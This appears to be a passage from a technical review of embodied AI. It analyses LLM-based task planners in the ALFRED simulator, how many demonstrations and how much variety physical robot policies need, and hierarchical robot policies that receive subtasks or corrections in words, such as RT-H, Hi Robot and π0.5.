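Zhai and colleagues examined how FLARE's failures in seen validation rooms varied with task length, measured by the number of steps in ALFRED's own plan. In tasks with up to seven steps, planning errors caused 38.9% of failures and failed interactions with objects caused 35.2%. In longer tasks, planning errors caused 68.7% of failures.

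These are shares of failures, so they could rise because planning gets worse or because other failures become rarer. The second explanation seems unlikely, since a longer task gives the agent more objects to find and handle. Zhai and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.89 between length and the share of planning errors, but they calculated it from overlapping groups (tasks with more than five steps, more than six, and so on), which makes a smooth trend more likely.

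They conclude that planning is now the main bottleneck in long tasks. This may be true of FLARE in familiar rooms, but vision is worse in unseen ones. Shi and colleagues found that perfect vision raised OPEx's success rate in unseen validation rooms from 35.91% to 59.43%, while removing its separate planner lowered it to 30.57%. The executor, another language model, then had to plan as well, so the smaller change doesn't measure the full value of planning. Still, these results suggest that vision continues to matter.

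Factors other than length also make a plan difficult. Shin and colleagues checked how often the initial plan was correct for each ALFRED task type in unseen validation rooms.

| Task type | Average subtasks | LLM-Planner | Socratic Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat an object and place it | 12.1 | 16.18% | 39.71% |
| Cool an object and place it | 9.7 | 10.09% | 68.81% |
| Clean an object and place it | 7.5 | 16.81% | 78.76% |
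| Place two objects | 7.3 | 12.35% | 16.05% |
| Stack an object in another and place both | 5.0 | 11.01% | 11.01% |
| Place an object | 3.4 | 16.00% | 43.00% |
| Examine an object under a lamp | 2.3 | 36.99% | 40.46% |

Socratic Planner does best on cleaning, one of the longer task types, and worst on stacking, one of the shorter ones. Shin and colleagues attribute the poor results on tasks with two objects to the simulator's rule that the agent can hold only one thing at a time. OPEx also kept trying to pick up a second object in the text-only ALFWorld. Its success rate rose from 73% to 84% when people supplied general facts about that environment and Shi and colleagues divided reasoning and acting between two models. A fact such as "you can hold one object" applies to every task, so stating it once can replace many sets of step-by-step instructions.

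### When supplied steps help a planner

Supplied steps should help more in long tasks if they prevent planning errors. Suppose the planner gets each subtask right 90% of the time and the controller carries out a correct subtask 95% of the time. The agent then completes about 62% of three-subtask tasks, and supplying correct steps raises this to 86%, a gain of 23 points. On 12-subtask tasks, correct steps raise the success rate from 15% to 54%, a gain of 39 points, but the controller still fails almost half of these tasks.

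The measured gains cover tasks of all lengths and show that planners with few examples rely more on step-by-step instructions. The table gives success in unseen test rooms.

| Agent | Goal alone | Goal and steps | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Planner | 13.41% | 16.42% | 22% |
| FLARE with LLaMA2 | 13.73% | 17.79% | 30% |
| FLARE with Vicuna | 18.05% | 22.04% | 22% |
| FLARE with GPT-3.5 | 25.38% | 31.79% | 25% |
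| FLARE with GPT-4 | 32.57% | 40.88% | 26% |
| CAPEAM | 43.69% | 46.11% | 6% |

Planners with 100 examples gain roughly a quarter from written steps, whereas CAPEAM gains 6%. Prompter gains 9% or 10% and FILM 8% or 14%, depending on which published scores one uses. CAPEAM, FILM and Prompter all learned to interpret goals from ALFRED's full training set. Written steps seem to make up for some of the training that the 100-example planners lack, for instance by stating the order of subtasks that ALFRED expects.

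A better planner may also make up for missing human-written steps. With the goal alone, AtomTree scores 41.20%, about the same as FLARE's 40.88% with human-written steps, and the two are equally close in seen test rooms. The agents use different language models, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a language model can provide much of what the steps gave FLARE. A direct test would use the same agent throughout and measure the gain from steps separately in short and long tasks.

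### Learning from feedback when few tasks have labels

AtomTree's language model doesn't change as it works through tasks. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *EPO*, instead train language models on feedback from the simulator, which lets them use tasks that have no expert plan or actions. Their agent has two models based on Llama 2. One turns instructions into subtasks, and the other turns each subtask into actions. Training takes four stages:

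1. Train both models to copy the correct subtasks and actions in the labelled part of the data.
2. Train a reward model to judge proposals. It receives the instruction, feedback from the room and a proposed answer, with correct answers labelled 1 and randomly chosen wrong ones labelled 0.
3. For each unlabelled task, score the possible answers with the reward model. Pair the best answer with each of the others.
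4. Train the agent's models to prefer the best answer in each pair.

The feedback consists of what the agent detects and whether its attempts to handle objects succeed. If an instruction mentions a cup but the agent has detected only a mug, "pick up mug" should score higher than "pick up cup", even though nobody has labelled the task.

The fourth stage uses a method called direct preference optimisation. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, the loss is

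− log σ(β log [π(w) / π₀(w)] − β log [π(l) / π₀(l)])

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model from the first stage, σ is the logistic function and β sets the scale. At the start π equals π₀, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. It falls as w becomes more likely relative to l. This only rewards a difference between the answers, so Zhao and colleagues add an ordinary imitation loss on w, which also keeps the output in the required format.

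The method helps most when labels are scarce. With 10% of the data labeled, copying alone gave 46.89% success in unseen validation rooms, and adding preference training on the other 90% raised this to 50.91%. With all the data labeled, copying alone gave 53.83% and the full method 54.81%. Preference training therefore closed more than half of the gap between copying with a tenth of the labels and copying with all of them.

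Feedback made a larger difference to the model that chooses actions. When trained only to copy demonstrations, it had a success rate of 29.07%, compared with 53.83% for a hand-written program doing the same job. Most objects in the demonstrations were out in the open, so the model often tried to pick up a pen without opening its drawer. When it also received feedback, its success rate rose to 51.16%, and preference training on data from its own attempts raised it to 55.42%.

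EPO completed 62.35% of test tasks in unseen rooms and 64.79% in seen ones, which put it first on the ALFRED leaderboard when the paper came out. Zhai and colleagues cite EPO but write that state-of-the-art methods still succeed on less than 50% of ALFRED tasks, which is wrong as a general statement about ALFRED.

EPO has inputs that AtomTree lacks. Its subtask model reads ALFRED's step-by-step instructions, even for the "unlabelled" tasks, so it needs fewer expert labels but still needs people to write the steps. The agent also explores the room first and records where it managed to handle each object. This probably explains why its path-weighted success is 83% of its unweighted success, while the ratio is under 50% for agents that search during the task. Given these advantages, Zhai and colleagues reasonably leave EPO out of their table of goal-only agents. But even without EPO, 50% is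 no longer a ceiling for goal-only agents, since ESCAPE reaches 56.04% in unseen rooms.

### What the planners take as given

All of these planners depend on an already trained vision system. In AtomTree, DeepSeek-V3 receives the word "lettuce" from an object detector. If the detector misses the lettuce or labels it as cabbage, the language model has no image with which to correct the error. Socratic Planner can check an image after a failure, but its controller still has to recognise the object and locate it in the room.

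The planners also work with a fixed list of actions. Kim and colleagues note that a language model asked to put a cooked potato in the fridge may suggest wrapping it in foil first, which ALFRED's agent can't do. LLM-Planner limits GPT-3's output to permitted words, and AtomTree lists its actions in the prompt. These measures keep the plan executable but don't help the agent learn new actions such as wrapping.

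Each action on the list needs a controller that can carry it out and detect whether it worked. ALFRED's simulator reports failed actions, and its "pick up" action doesn't require the agent to grip the object. Shin and colleagues tested their planner on a physical robot arm, with 14 objects on a table, five permitted actions and 60 instructions that took 8.8 subtasks on average. The plans were correct for 81.7% of the instructions, but the arm completed only 53.3%. LLM-Planner, given nine examples, planned 61.7% correctly and completed 46.7%. Shin and colleagues' planner therefore produced 12 more correct plans than LLM-Planner but only four more completed tasks.

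## How many demonstrations physical robots need, and how far the skill carries over

FILM did not have to learn to pick up objects, because ALFRED's simulator does that in response to a single command. A physical robot has to produce the movement itself. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) used recordings of a person steering a small robot arm to pick up a felt ball and drop it in a basket. The recordings average 17 seconds and 514 frames, and each frame contains a target position for each of the arm's six motors. Picking up and placing the ball would take two commands in ALFRED, but it takes about 3,000 numbers on this arm, and a few wrong values near the ball can make the gripper miss.

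Engineers can program such a movement by hand if the objects are simple. Kabir, He and colleagues (2026) do this for coloured blocks in *WorldAug*. Their software finds the block's top surface in a depth image, opens the gripper to fit the shorter side and plans a path around other objects. They use it only to produce demonstrations for training a policy. They warn that irregular or partly hidden objects may need a different method.

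### How a model learns to move an arm

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models. Each starts as a vision-language model, a network that has learned from images and text to do things like answer questions about a picture. Engineers then train it on robot demonstrations. The Astribot Team's *Mind to Hand* (2025) gives the usual objective, which is to make the average of this quantity as large as possible:

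log π(aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₕ | oₜ, ℓ)

Here oₜ is the camera images and joint positions at step t, ℓ is the instruction in words, and the a's are the next stretch of actions in the demonstration. This is behaviour cloning with action chunks and an added instruction. In one training step on the ball task, the network might receive the images recorded when the gripper was just above the ball and the sentence "Pick up the green ball and place it in the basket". The correct answer is the next 50 sets of motor positions in the recording.

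A language model normally outputs words, so engineers need a way to express movements as words. The simplest way is to divide the range of each motor into 256 intervals and treat each interval as a word. Fifty steps with six motors then take 300 words and cover less than two seconds of movement. The Astribot Team shortens these sequences with a library of common small movements, which it finds by grouping similar movements in a large set of recordings.

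Another solution, which the widely used model π0.5 relies on, is to attach a smaller network called an action expert. It produces the whole chunk as ordinary numbers. During training, the program mixes a recorded chunk a with random noise ω,

τa + (1 − τ)ω,

where τ is between 0 and 1, and the action expert learns the direction that leads from the noise to the recording. In use it starts from pure noise and moves in that direction in ten small steps, until it has a chunk that the arm can carry out.

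### One task with 12 to 200 demonstrations

Cowling compared four policies on the ball task. ACT and Diffusion Policy learned it from scratch, except for an image network pretrained on photographs. SmolVLA and the larger π0.5 are vision-language-action models pretrained on demonstrations from other robots. At each amount of data, all four policies learned from the same demonstrations, apart from one change for Diffusion Policy. Each trained model attempted the task from the same ten arrangements of the balls, with 30 seconds per attempt and two red balls on the table as distractors.

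| Demonstrations | ACT | π0.5 | SmolVLA | Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 of 40 | 16 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 0 of 20 |
| 25 | 11 of 40 | 28 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 6 of 20 |
| 50 | 18 of 40 | 27 of 40 | 21 of 40 | 25 of 50 |
| 100 | 37 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 6 of 30 |
| 200 | 35 of 40 | 29 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 12 of 30 |

With 25 demonstrations, π0.5 succeeded 70% of the time. ACT needed between 50 and 100 to do as well, so pretraining saved between 25 and 75 demonstrations. That is only 7 to 21 minutes of recorded movement, not counting the time to put the balls back. The saving would matter much more to someone teaching a robot a hundred tasks.

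Pretraining seems to have taught π0.5 to reach for the right object, but holding a felt ball with this gripper remained difficult. In recordings of the attempts with 12 demonstrations, π0.5 got the ball between the gripper's jaws in 27 of 40 attempts, and ACT did so in 6 of 60. With 25 or more demonstrations, π0.5 got the ball between the jaws in 37 or 38 of 40 attempts but carried it in only 28 to 31. ACT often lost its grip at 25 and 50 demonstrations and rarely at 100.

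ACT's apparent lead at 100 and 200 demonstrations is less certain. A success rate from 40 attempts has a margin of error of about 15 points, and Cowling tested the two policies on different days in different light. Training length is a bigger problem because it was the same for every amount of data. π0.5 therefore trained on each frame about 31 times with 12 demonstrations but only twice with 200. Longer training might have raised its plateau.

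Pretraining also doesn't help if the rest of the training goes wrong. With SmolVLA, the arm never started moving in 94 of 200 attempts. When Cowling trained π0.5 with low-rank adapters, which changed only 0.07% of its weights, it succeeded in 4 of 110 attempts. Training the whole action expert raised this to 130 of 200, a gain of 61 percentage points. Only ACT gained more than that from having 200 demonstrations instead of 12.

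The demonstrations typically opened with 2.8 seconds in which the operator hadn't moved yet, and Diffusion Policy apparently learned from this to stay still. It failed to start in 106 of 110 attempts. More recordings with the same idle opening didn't solve the problem. After Cowling cut the idle openings, the policy failed to start in 15 of 150 attempts, and the table shows the results from after this change. ACT and π0.5 learned from the uncut recordings and always started, which Cowling can't fully explain.

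For other tasks, 50 demonstrations often seem to be too few. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot data, describes ArmnetBench, a public release with 600 demonstrations of 12 tabletop tasks, an average of 50 per task. The release also includes 3,118 attempts at these tasks by learned policies, of which 2,288 failed.

### New places and new objects

All of Cowling's tests used the same table and kind of ball as the demonstrations, and the balls lay within the area the demonstrations covered, so the results don't show whether the skill would carry over to another room. Lin, Hu and colleagues studied this directly in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024, revised June 2026). They varied the number of environments, the number of objects, and the number of demonstrations for each object in each environment.

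People recorded the demonstrations with portable hand-held grippers. In one task, the robot had to pick up a computer mouse and put it on a mouse pad, facing forwards. In another, it had to pick up a drink bottle, tilt it over a mug and put it down on a coaster. The cap stayed on during tests, so no water flowed. For the main experiment, the team used a different object in each of 32 places and recorded 120 demonstrations per environment-object pair. They discarded about a tenth of the demonstrations because the gripper's position tracking had failed.

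They then trained 21 policies for each task on different parts of this data and ran each policy 40 times, in eight new places with new objects. A tester awarded up to three points for each stage of the task, and the score is the share of possible points earned. The table shows the scores for the mouse task, with approximate numbers of demonstrations per pair.

| Pairs in training | 14 per pair | 28 per pair | 56 per pair | 111 per pair |
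|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | not tested | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 32 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

More pairs help in every column of the table. More demonstrations per pair help at first, but going from 56 to 111 makes almost no difference. With the total held at about 445 demonstrations, four pairs with 111 demonstrations each gave a score of 0.39, eight with 56 gave 0.57, sixteen with 28 gave 0.75, and thirty-two with 14 gave 0.85. Spreading the same amount of recording over eight times as many places and objects more than doubled the score.

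Lin and colleagues recommend recording in as many places as possible, with one object in each and about 50 demonstrations per object. With 32 place-object pairs, this comes to 1,600 demonstrations per task. They tested this approach on two further tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger, for which four people collected all the data in one afternoon. Success rates in new places were 87.5% and 90%, compared with 85% for pouring and 92.5% for the mouse task. In one of the eight test places, however, the pouring policy succeeded in only two of five attempts.

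New places were harder than new objects. With eight training objects in a single place, policies scored about 0.80 on new objects in that place for both tasks. With one object in eight training places, they scored 0.69 in new places for pouring and 0.60 for the mouse task. Lin and colleagues ran these tests separately, so the comparison is rough.

### Using the power law

The gap between a policy's score and a perfect score of 1 follows an approximate power law:

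gap = β × (number of pairs)^α

A power law with a negative α means that every doubling of the number of pairs reduces the gap by the same percentage. Fitting this formula to the six mouse scores with all demonstrations included gives

gap ≈ 1.26 ÷ pairs^0.683.

Doubling the number of pairs therefore multiplies the gap by 0.62, and halving the gap takes 2.8 times as many pairs. The formula can also be inverted to estimate how many pairs a given score requires.

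| Target score | Pairs needed | Demonstrations, at 50 per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 41 | 2,050 |
| 0.95 | 113 | 5,650 |
| 0.99 | 1,191 | 59,550 |

Raising the score from 0.90 to 0.99 would take 29 times as much data, or 1,191 pairs. Lin and colleagues give the same figure, but they haven't tested it, and it lies far beyond the 32 pairs in their data. The pouring scores give a flatter curve, 1.07 ÷ pairs^0.579, which would put the requirement at about 3,200 pairs. The formula behind the 1,191 figure also predicts a gap of 1.26 from a perfect score for a single pair, when the largest possible gap is 1.

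*Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) trained 76 policies on two other tasks and also found that more varied objects helped, with diminishing returns. It argues for a curve that levels off at the maximum score instead of an unbounded power law. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that researchers usually estimate physical robots' success rates from tens or hundreds of trials, which leaves any exponent very uncertain. It is much better established that more varied objects help than how much they help.

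So few places were enough partly because the network had already been trained on other data. Lin and colleagues used DINOv2, an image network pretrained on a huge collection of pictures. When they trained the same network from scratch on about 1,800 pouring demonstrations from all 32 places, the score was 0.03 instead of 0.90. The demonstrations were enough to teach pouring in unfamiliar surroundings, but far too few to also teach the network to interpret images.

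### Which kind of variety helps

Two studies from November 2026 also varied the training conditions one at a time. *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026) spread 1,000 demonstrations of cup stacking over 10 to 1,000 simulated scenes, which differed in objects, layouts and backgrounds. Generalisation improved clearly as the number of scenes grew. When only the number of demonstrations grew, success levelled off. Corrective demonstrations, which started from the policy's own failures as in DAgger, raised success further.

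*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) further trained an existing policy on tasks with more scenes or more objects. Training on more scenes with one object raised success in new scenes by up to 36.5 points. The same training at first made the policy worse on new objects, and the policy recovered as scenes were added under only one of the two training methods. Training with eight objects improved performance on new objects, but training with one or four made it worse. Varied training therefore helps mainly with the kind of variation it includes.

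Results from Kabir and colleagues fit this pattern. Their system starts from one demonstration for each of eight coloured blocks. One robot arm then repeats the task on its own with the block in new positions, while a second robot adds distractors and moves them. The team fine-tuned π0.5 on three datasets and tested it with the blocks in varied positions.

| Training data | Success without distractors | Success with 11 distractors |
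|---|---|---|
| 16 demonstrations by people | 2 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| 184 automatic, varied positions | 11 of 24 | not tested |
| 480 automatic, varied positions and distractors | 23 of 24 | 16 of 24 |

The larger sets are also more varied, so the table doesn't show how much of the effect comes from size and how much from variety. In a further test, the best policy succeeded 78% of the time with six distractors of the same shape as the target but a different colour, and only 21% of the time with six of the same colour but a different shape. Kabir and colleagues conclude that the policy relies more on colour than on shape. Part of the explanation is that their set of objects contains at most four of any colour, so the policy had never trained with more than three distractors in the target's colour. Training had varied the target's position in every episode, and moving the target changed success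 rates by less than six points.

*MolmoB0T* (2026) appears to contradict the emphasis on variety. It trained policies on simulated demonstrations and tested them on a physical robot. Picking kept improving with more demonstrations while the number of rooms and object categories stayed fixed. More object categories helped in simulation, but the benefit soon levelled off on the physical robot. The policy did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar categories, which suggests that the underlying vision-language model already encoded enough about what different objects look like.

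Two explanations could reconcile this with the other results. First, variety that pretraining already supplied may not be worth recording again. Second, additional demonstrations rarely just repeat earlier ones. If the simulator puts the object in a new position each time, the arm has to reach and grip it differently, so more demonstrations also bring more varied movements. *MolmoB0T* itself concludes that variety in shapes and interactions matters more than variety in how rooms look.

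On this evidence, the number of demonstrations mainly determines whether a robot can perform a movement at all under familiar conditions. ACT needed up to 100 demonstrations for the ball task. Once a robot can perform the movement, how far the skill carries over depends mostly on how varied the demonstrations are, and on whether they vary in the same way as the situations the robot will meet.

### Why tight tolerances need more demonstrations

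Variety is less important for a robot that does the same job on a production line every day. There the difficulty is often precision. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, measured how many demonstrations a simulated arm needs to push a square peg into a square hole, and changed the clearance between the two. They found that the number N needed for a given success rate follows

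log₂ N = m ÷ (P − c) + n

where P is the clearance, and m and n are constants that depend on the task and on the target success rate. The constant c is the limit of the system's precision. As P approaches c, the required number of demonstrations grows without bound. For a 70% success rate on the peg task, m is 14.95, n is 7.55 and c is 2.35 mm. At a clearance of 5 mm, log₂ N is 14.95 ÷ 2.65 + 7.55, or 13.19, so N is about 9,400.

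| Clearance | Demonstrations for 70% success |
|---|---|
| 10 mm | 730 |
| 7 mm | 1,700 |
| 6 mm | 3,200 |
| 5 mm | 9,400 |

Halving the clearance from 10 to 5 mm multiplies the number of demonstrations the arm needs by 13. The figures for 5 and 6 mm are extrapolations, because the largest training set Xu and colleagues list has 2,000 demonstrations. Reliability is also harder to improve at tighter clearances. To halve the failure rate, the arm needs 2.6 times as many demonstrations at 10 mm and about 38 times as many at 4 mm.

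For the same task, the limit c depends on the robot's cameras and on how much the demonstrations vary. When Xu and colleagues removed the camera on the arm's wrist, c rose from 2.35 to 3.85 mm, so by the formula no number of demonstrations would be enough for a clearance of 3 mm. Varying only the positions of the objects, and not their sizes and angles, lowered c to 1.00 mm. This reverses the advice for a robot that has to work in many homes. If a robot will never encounter the extra variety, demonstrating it wastes training data.

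The most surprising change was to the expert. The original expert, a program, made two small corrections at the mouth of the hole before pushing the peg in, and succeeded about 98% of the time at 5 mm. A second expert pushed the peg straight in and succeeded half the time, but Xu and colleagues kept only its successful attempts, and the policy trained on these had a c of 1.27 mm. They argue that the first expert's corrections made its demonstrations ambiguous, because nearly the same image could come before a correction or before the final push.

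This seems to conflict with the advice to include recoveries in the demonstrations to protect against compounding error. The difference may be that the cautious expert made its corrections whether or not the peg was out of line, so they didn't show the policy how to respond to an error.

Xu and colleagues trained only one policy for each combination of clearance and data size. The law also fits their other two tasks, stacking thin blocks and rolling a ball to a target, but they ran all their experiments in simulation, and nobody has yet confirmed it on a physical robot. The practical advice is plausible even if the exact formula is wrong. If a robot keeps missing by a few millimetres, a better camera position or cleaner demonstrations may help more than thousands of extra recordings.

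### New homes, robots and tasks

A household robot needs to work in homes where nobody has recorded demonstrations. The 2025 π0.5 study tested this with wheeled robots. It trained versions of the model on household demonstrations from between 3 and 104 locations, and gave each version the same number of distinct examples to separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. On tasks such as making a bed and putting dishes in the sink, scores in new test homes generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes. In ALFRED, by contrast, the agent ABP completed only a third as many tasks in new rooms as in familiar ones.

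The household demonstrations were not enough by themselves. Without the rest of the training data, which came from other robots, laboratory tasks and the web, scores fell sharply, even for the version trained in the test homes. The scores give partial credit, so a robot that puts half the dishes in the sink gets about 50%. Physical Intelligence, which makes π0.5, says the model is far from perfect and doesn't always succeed on the first try. The company designed it to do familiar kinds of tasks in new places, not to acquire new skills.

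Skills can also carry over to another robot body. *Physical AI* cites a 2025 study by Ai and colleagues that trained walking robots in many computer-generated shapes. Adding new shapes improved performance on unfamiliar bodies much more than adding data for the same shapes, and the best policy worked on two physical robots without further training. For arms, The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that a newer model, π0.7, which had learned folding from other robots, folded T-shirts with 80% success on an industrial robot for which nobody had recorded any folding.

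Carrying skills over to entirely new tasks is harder, and there is less evidence that it works. Lin and colleagues didn't test it because they expected to need data from thousands of tasks. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) claims "the first signs" of recombining skills from different tasks, for example to use unfamiliar kitchen appliances. The claim is cautious, although the company also presents the model as a step change, and the examples don't show how often new combinations fail.

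*Teach and Grow* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that handles new tasks without training a policy on them. The system gives a few successful demonstrations to GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose AI model, which identifies the subgoals the demonstrations share. For each subgoal, the model writes a reusable skill that specifies what should change, when the skill applies and how to check the result. When the robot uses a skill, separate software calculates the grip and the path from the current camera images. The system succeeded in 99.9% of episodes on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and in 92.4% on a version with altered conditions.

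A few demonstrations are enough here because they only have to convey the strategy, while existing planners, controllers and trained policies produce the movement. FILM similarly used a route planner for its movements. Nie and colleagues found that the AI model could complete some tasks without demonstrations, but not reliably enough to keep the resulting skills. Their approach greatly reduces the number of demonstrations needed for a new task if the robot already has software that can grip the object. Someone may still have to record a hundred demonstrations for a felt ball that keeps slipping out of the gripper.

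## Step-by-step guidance given to a robot while it works

A robot may have learned from demonstrations how to pick up a plate, open a drawer and wipe a counter, but "clean the kitchen" doesn't specify which to do first. In simulated households, a planner can name the steps and ready-made controllers carry them out. Many physical robots now have a similar division inside the policy, where one level names the next subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate", and another turns those words and the camera images into movements. People don't have to write the steps, but they can still supply or change them while the robot works.

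### Two levels joined by words

Write o for the robot's camera images and joint positions, g for the goal, s for the subtask and a for the next chunk of actions. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, split the policy into two factors:

π(a, s | o, g) = π(a | o, s) × π(s | o, g)

Given the goal "put away the dishes" and an image of a counter, the network first writes a subtask, such as "pick up the plate". The same network, with its action expert, then produces about a second of movement. According to the formula, the goal is used only to choose the subtask, so it can affect the arm only through the subtask's words.

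An early form of this design used much smaller steps. *RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to predict a phrase such as "move arm forward" or "rotate arm right", and then to predict the action from that phrase, the image and the task. "Pour a cup" and "pick up a coke can" are worded differently but start with the same movements. The phrases make this overlap explicit, so demonstrations of one task can help the model learn the other.

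On eight difficult tasks, such as opening a jar of pistachios, RT-H succeeded 40% of the time. RT-2, an earlier model that predicts actions directly from the task, succeeded 25% of the time. Each model had 80 attempts, so the gap is about two standard errors. Performance dropped sharply when Belkhale and colleagues replaced every phrase with an arbitrary number, so the words themselves helped, probably because similar movements have similar descriptions.

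*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate network for each of the two levels. The upper network reads the user's request and the images and issues a short command, once a second or immediately when the user says something. The lower network is π0, the predecessor of π0.5. It is good at short commands but not at requests like "make me a vegetarian sandwich".

π0.7, released in April 2026, also works from subtasks. Physical Intelligence randomly left out parts of the prompt during training, so the model can receive its subtasks from a learned upper level or from a person, or do without them.

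### How recordings get their subtasks

Teleoperation recordings contain images and movements but no subtasks, so a person or program has to add them. Belkhale and colleagues found that people often misjudged when one movement ended and the next began, or which way the arm was going, so they used a program instead. At each step, it checks nine quantities: three for the gripper's position, three for its rotation, two for the robot's base and one for opening or closing the gripper. It drops the small changes and lists the others, largest first. If the arm is mostly moving forward while the gripper starts to close, the label is "move arm forward and close gripper". The program can produce over 2,500 such phrases without human labelling.

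Labels like "pick up one piece of lettuce" are harder to automate because they depend on what the objects are. Shi and colleagues divided their recordings into labelled skills lasting one to three seconds. They then gave each label and its images to a vision-language model, which generated a request that could have led to that skill, such as "Can you add some lettuce for me?" The upper level learned from these requests to turn ordinary speech into a short command.

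For π0.5, people labelled the subtasks in all the robot recordings of multi-stage tasks. Expert users also gave demonstrations using only words, telling the robot what to do one subtask at a time while its already trained low-level policy carried out the commands. These demonstrations show which command to give in situations that the robot's own actions have led to, so they resemble the data that DAgger collects, with a short phrase in place of each corrected action.

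A language model can also write explanations to go with the labels. *HALO* (2026) gives a model the goal, the planned subtasks and a description of the arm movements, and prompts it to write the robot's reasoning in the first person, in under 50 words per segment. The model must not state that a subtask has started while the arm is idle. The resulting text fits the movements, but the model wrote it afterwards, so it may differ from what the person steering the robot was thinking.

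### What the subtask level adds

Black and colleagues tested seven ways of choosing π0.5's subtasks in rooms that were not in the training data. They again scored the four household tasks with partial credit, and they ran about 40 attempts for each version.

| What chose the subtasks | Result |
|---|---|
| π0.5 | Best |
| Nothing, but π0.5 had learned from subtask labels | Second best |
| A human expert | Below π0.5 |
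| π0.5, trained without the spoken instructions | Significantly worse than π0.5 |
| π0.5, trained without web data | Significantly worse than π0.5 |
| Nothing, and no subtask labels in training | Significantly worse than π0.5 |
| GPT-4, given a list of common subtasks | Worst |

The version in the second row received the goal directly and never output a subtask, yet it kept much of the benefit. Learning to predict subtasks seems to improve the network even if it doesn't write them out later. Similarly, in ALFRED, written steps added only a few points for agents that had already learned to interpret goals.

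The spoken instructions made up only about 11% of the upper level's examples from mobile robots, but leaving them out clearly hurt performance. They may have had such a large effect because they show which commands work when the robot's own lower level carries them out, whereas most of the other labels describe what a person did while steering the robot.

Surprisingly, π0.5 also beat the human expert. The expert presumably knew how to put dishes in a sink but might not have known which wording and timing suited this robot. With about 40 attempts per version, chance could also explain a small difference.

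In Hi Robot's tests, the person did better than the model, probably because the requests were harder. For example, a user might ask the robot to clear away the rubbish but leave the dishes. The table shows Physical Intelligence's results for the table-clearing task. The middle column is the share of commands that fitted the request and the scene. For the policy with no upper level, an evaluator judged what the robot seemed to be trying to do.

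| What gave the commands | Correct commands | Objects correctly dealt with |
|---|---|---|
| No upper level | 36% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 63% |
| Hi Robot | 74% | 77% |
| A human expert | 100% | 82% |

On the table-clearing task, replacing Hi Robot's commands with a person's added only 5 points and still left the robot 18 points short of a perfect score. For this task, these figures don't support Shi and colleagues' conclusion that failures come more from reasoning than from the arm's execution.

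GPT-4o often gave instructions that didn't fit the situation once the robot started moving. It told the robot to pick up another object when its gripper was full, and once to "pick up bermuda triangle". Both GPT models in these comparisons are several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of how well an outside model would choose subtasks today. In Nie and colleagues' system, a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, identified useful subgoals from a few demonstrations.

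### Correcting a robot in words

Suppose RT-H is holding an oatmeal packet and about to miss the bowl. A correction works like this:

1. The screen shows the phrase that the model has predicted, such as "move arm forward".
2. The operator presses a key and types "move arm left".
3. The typed phrase replaces the predicted one, and the model chooses the next action from it, the image and the task.
4. At regular intervals, the system asks whether to keep the correction, change it or return control to the model.

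RT-H adapts its movements to the scene, even when the instruction is the same. "Move arm left" brings an oatmeal packet above a bowl in one task and lines up a lid with its jar in another. When a person corrected it live, RT-H succeeded almost every time.

Belkhale and colleagues then collected 30 successful corrected episodes for each of the eight tasks and trained the model to predict the phrases people had typed. They did not train it on the corrected actions, because it could already carry out the phrases. For comparison, people corrected RT-2 by taking over the arm with virtual-reality controls, also for 30 episodes per task.

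| Model and type of correction | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| RT-H, typed phrases | 40% | 63% |
| RT-2, teleoperation | 25% | 13% |

Learning from words clearly worked better here. Thirty episodes may be enough to teach a model when to output "move arm left" but too few to teach it new movements. The teleoperated corrections may also have differed too much from RT-2's original training data. More data or further rounds of correction might have helped RT-2, so the drop to 13% doesn't show that physical corrections are generally harmful. Other methods use physical corrections successfully as part of reward-based training.

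Unlike teleoperation, corrections in words can only trigger movements that the lower level can make. If the operator types "move arm left" and the arm overshoots the bowl, another phrase may not help. RT-H also got worse at one task after the training. It often grasped the oatmeal packet but then kept predicting "close gripper", and the repeated phrase made the fault easy to diagnose.

Hi Robot accepts less precise corrections. If a user says "that's not trash" while the robot is holding a bowl, the system transcribes the sentence and runs the upper level at once. Because the image shows the bowl, the upper level can identify what "that" refers to and have the robot put the bowl back. It learned to do this from invented interjections. A version trained without invented requests and interjections ignored such remarks and put pickles in a sandwich for a user who had ruled them out.

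With π0.7, a person can talk a robot through a task for which nobody has recorded demonstrations. When Physical Intelligence asked the robot to put a sweet potato in an air fryer, it made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when someone gave it instructions one step at a time. After several such sessions, the company trained an upper level on the spoken steps, and the robot then performed the task without help. The closest recordings the company could find in the training data were two of a robot closing an air fryer and some from a different robot arm. The announcement gives no success rates, so it is unclear how reliable the robot became.

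### What words leave open

An instruction to open the fridge door doesn't specify how a robot should grasp the handle. Paxton (2026), in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, gives the example of putting away groceries, where a user may want the labels arranged a certain way and the jars pushed to one side. A long enough description could cover such preferences, but few people would want to write it.

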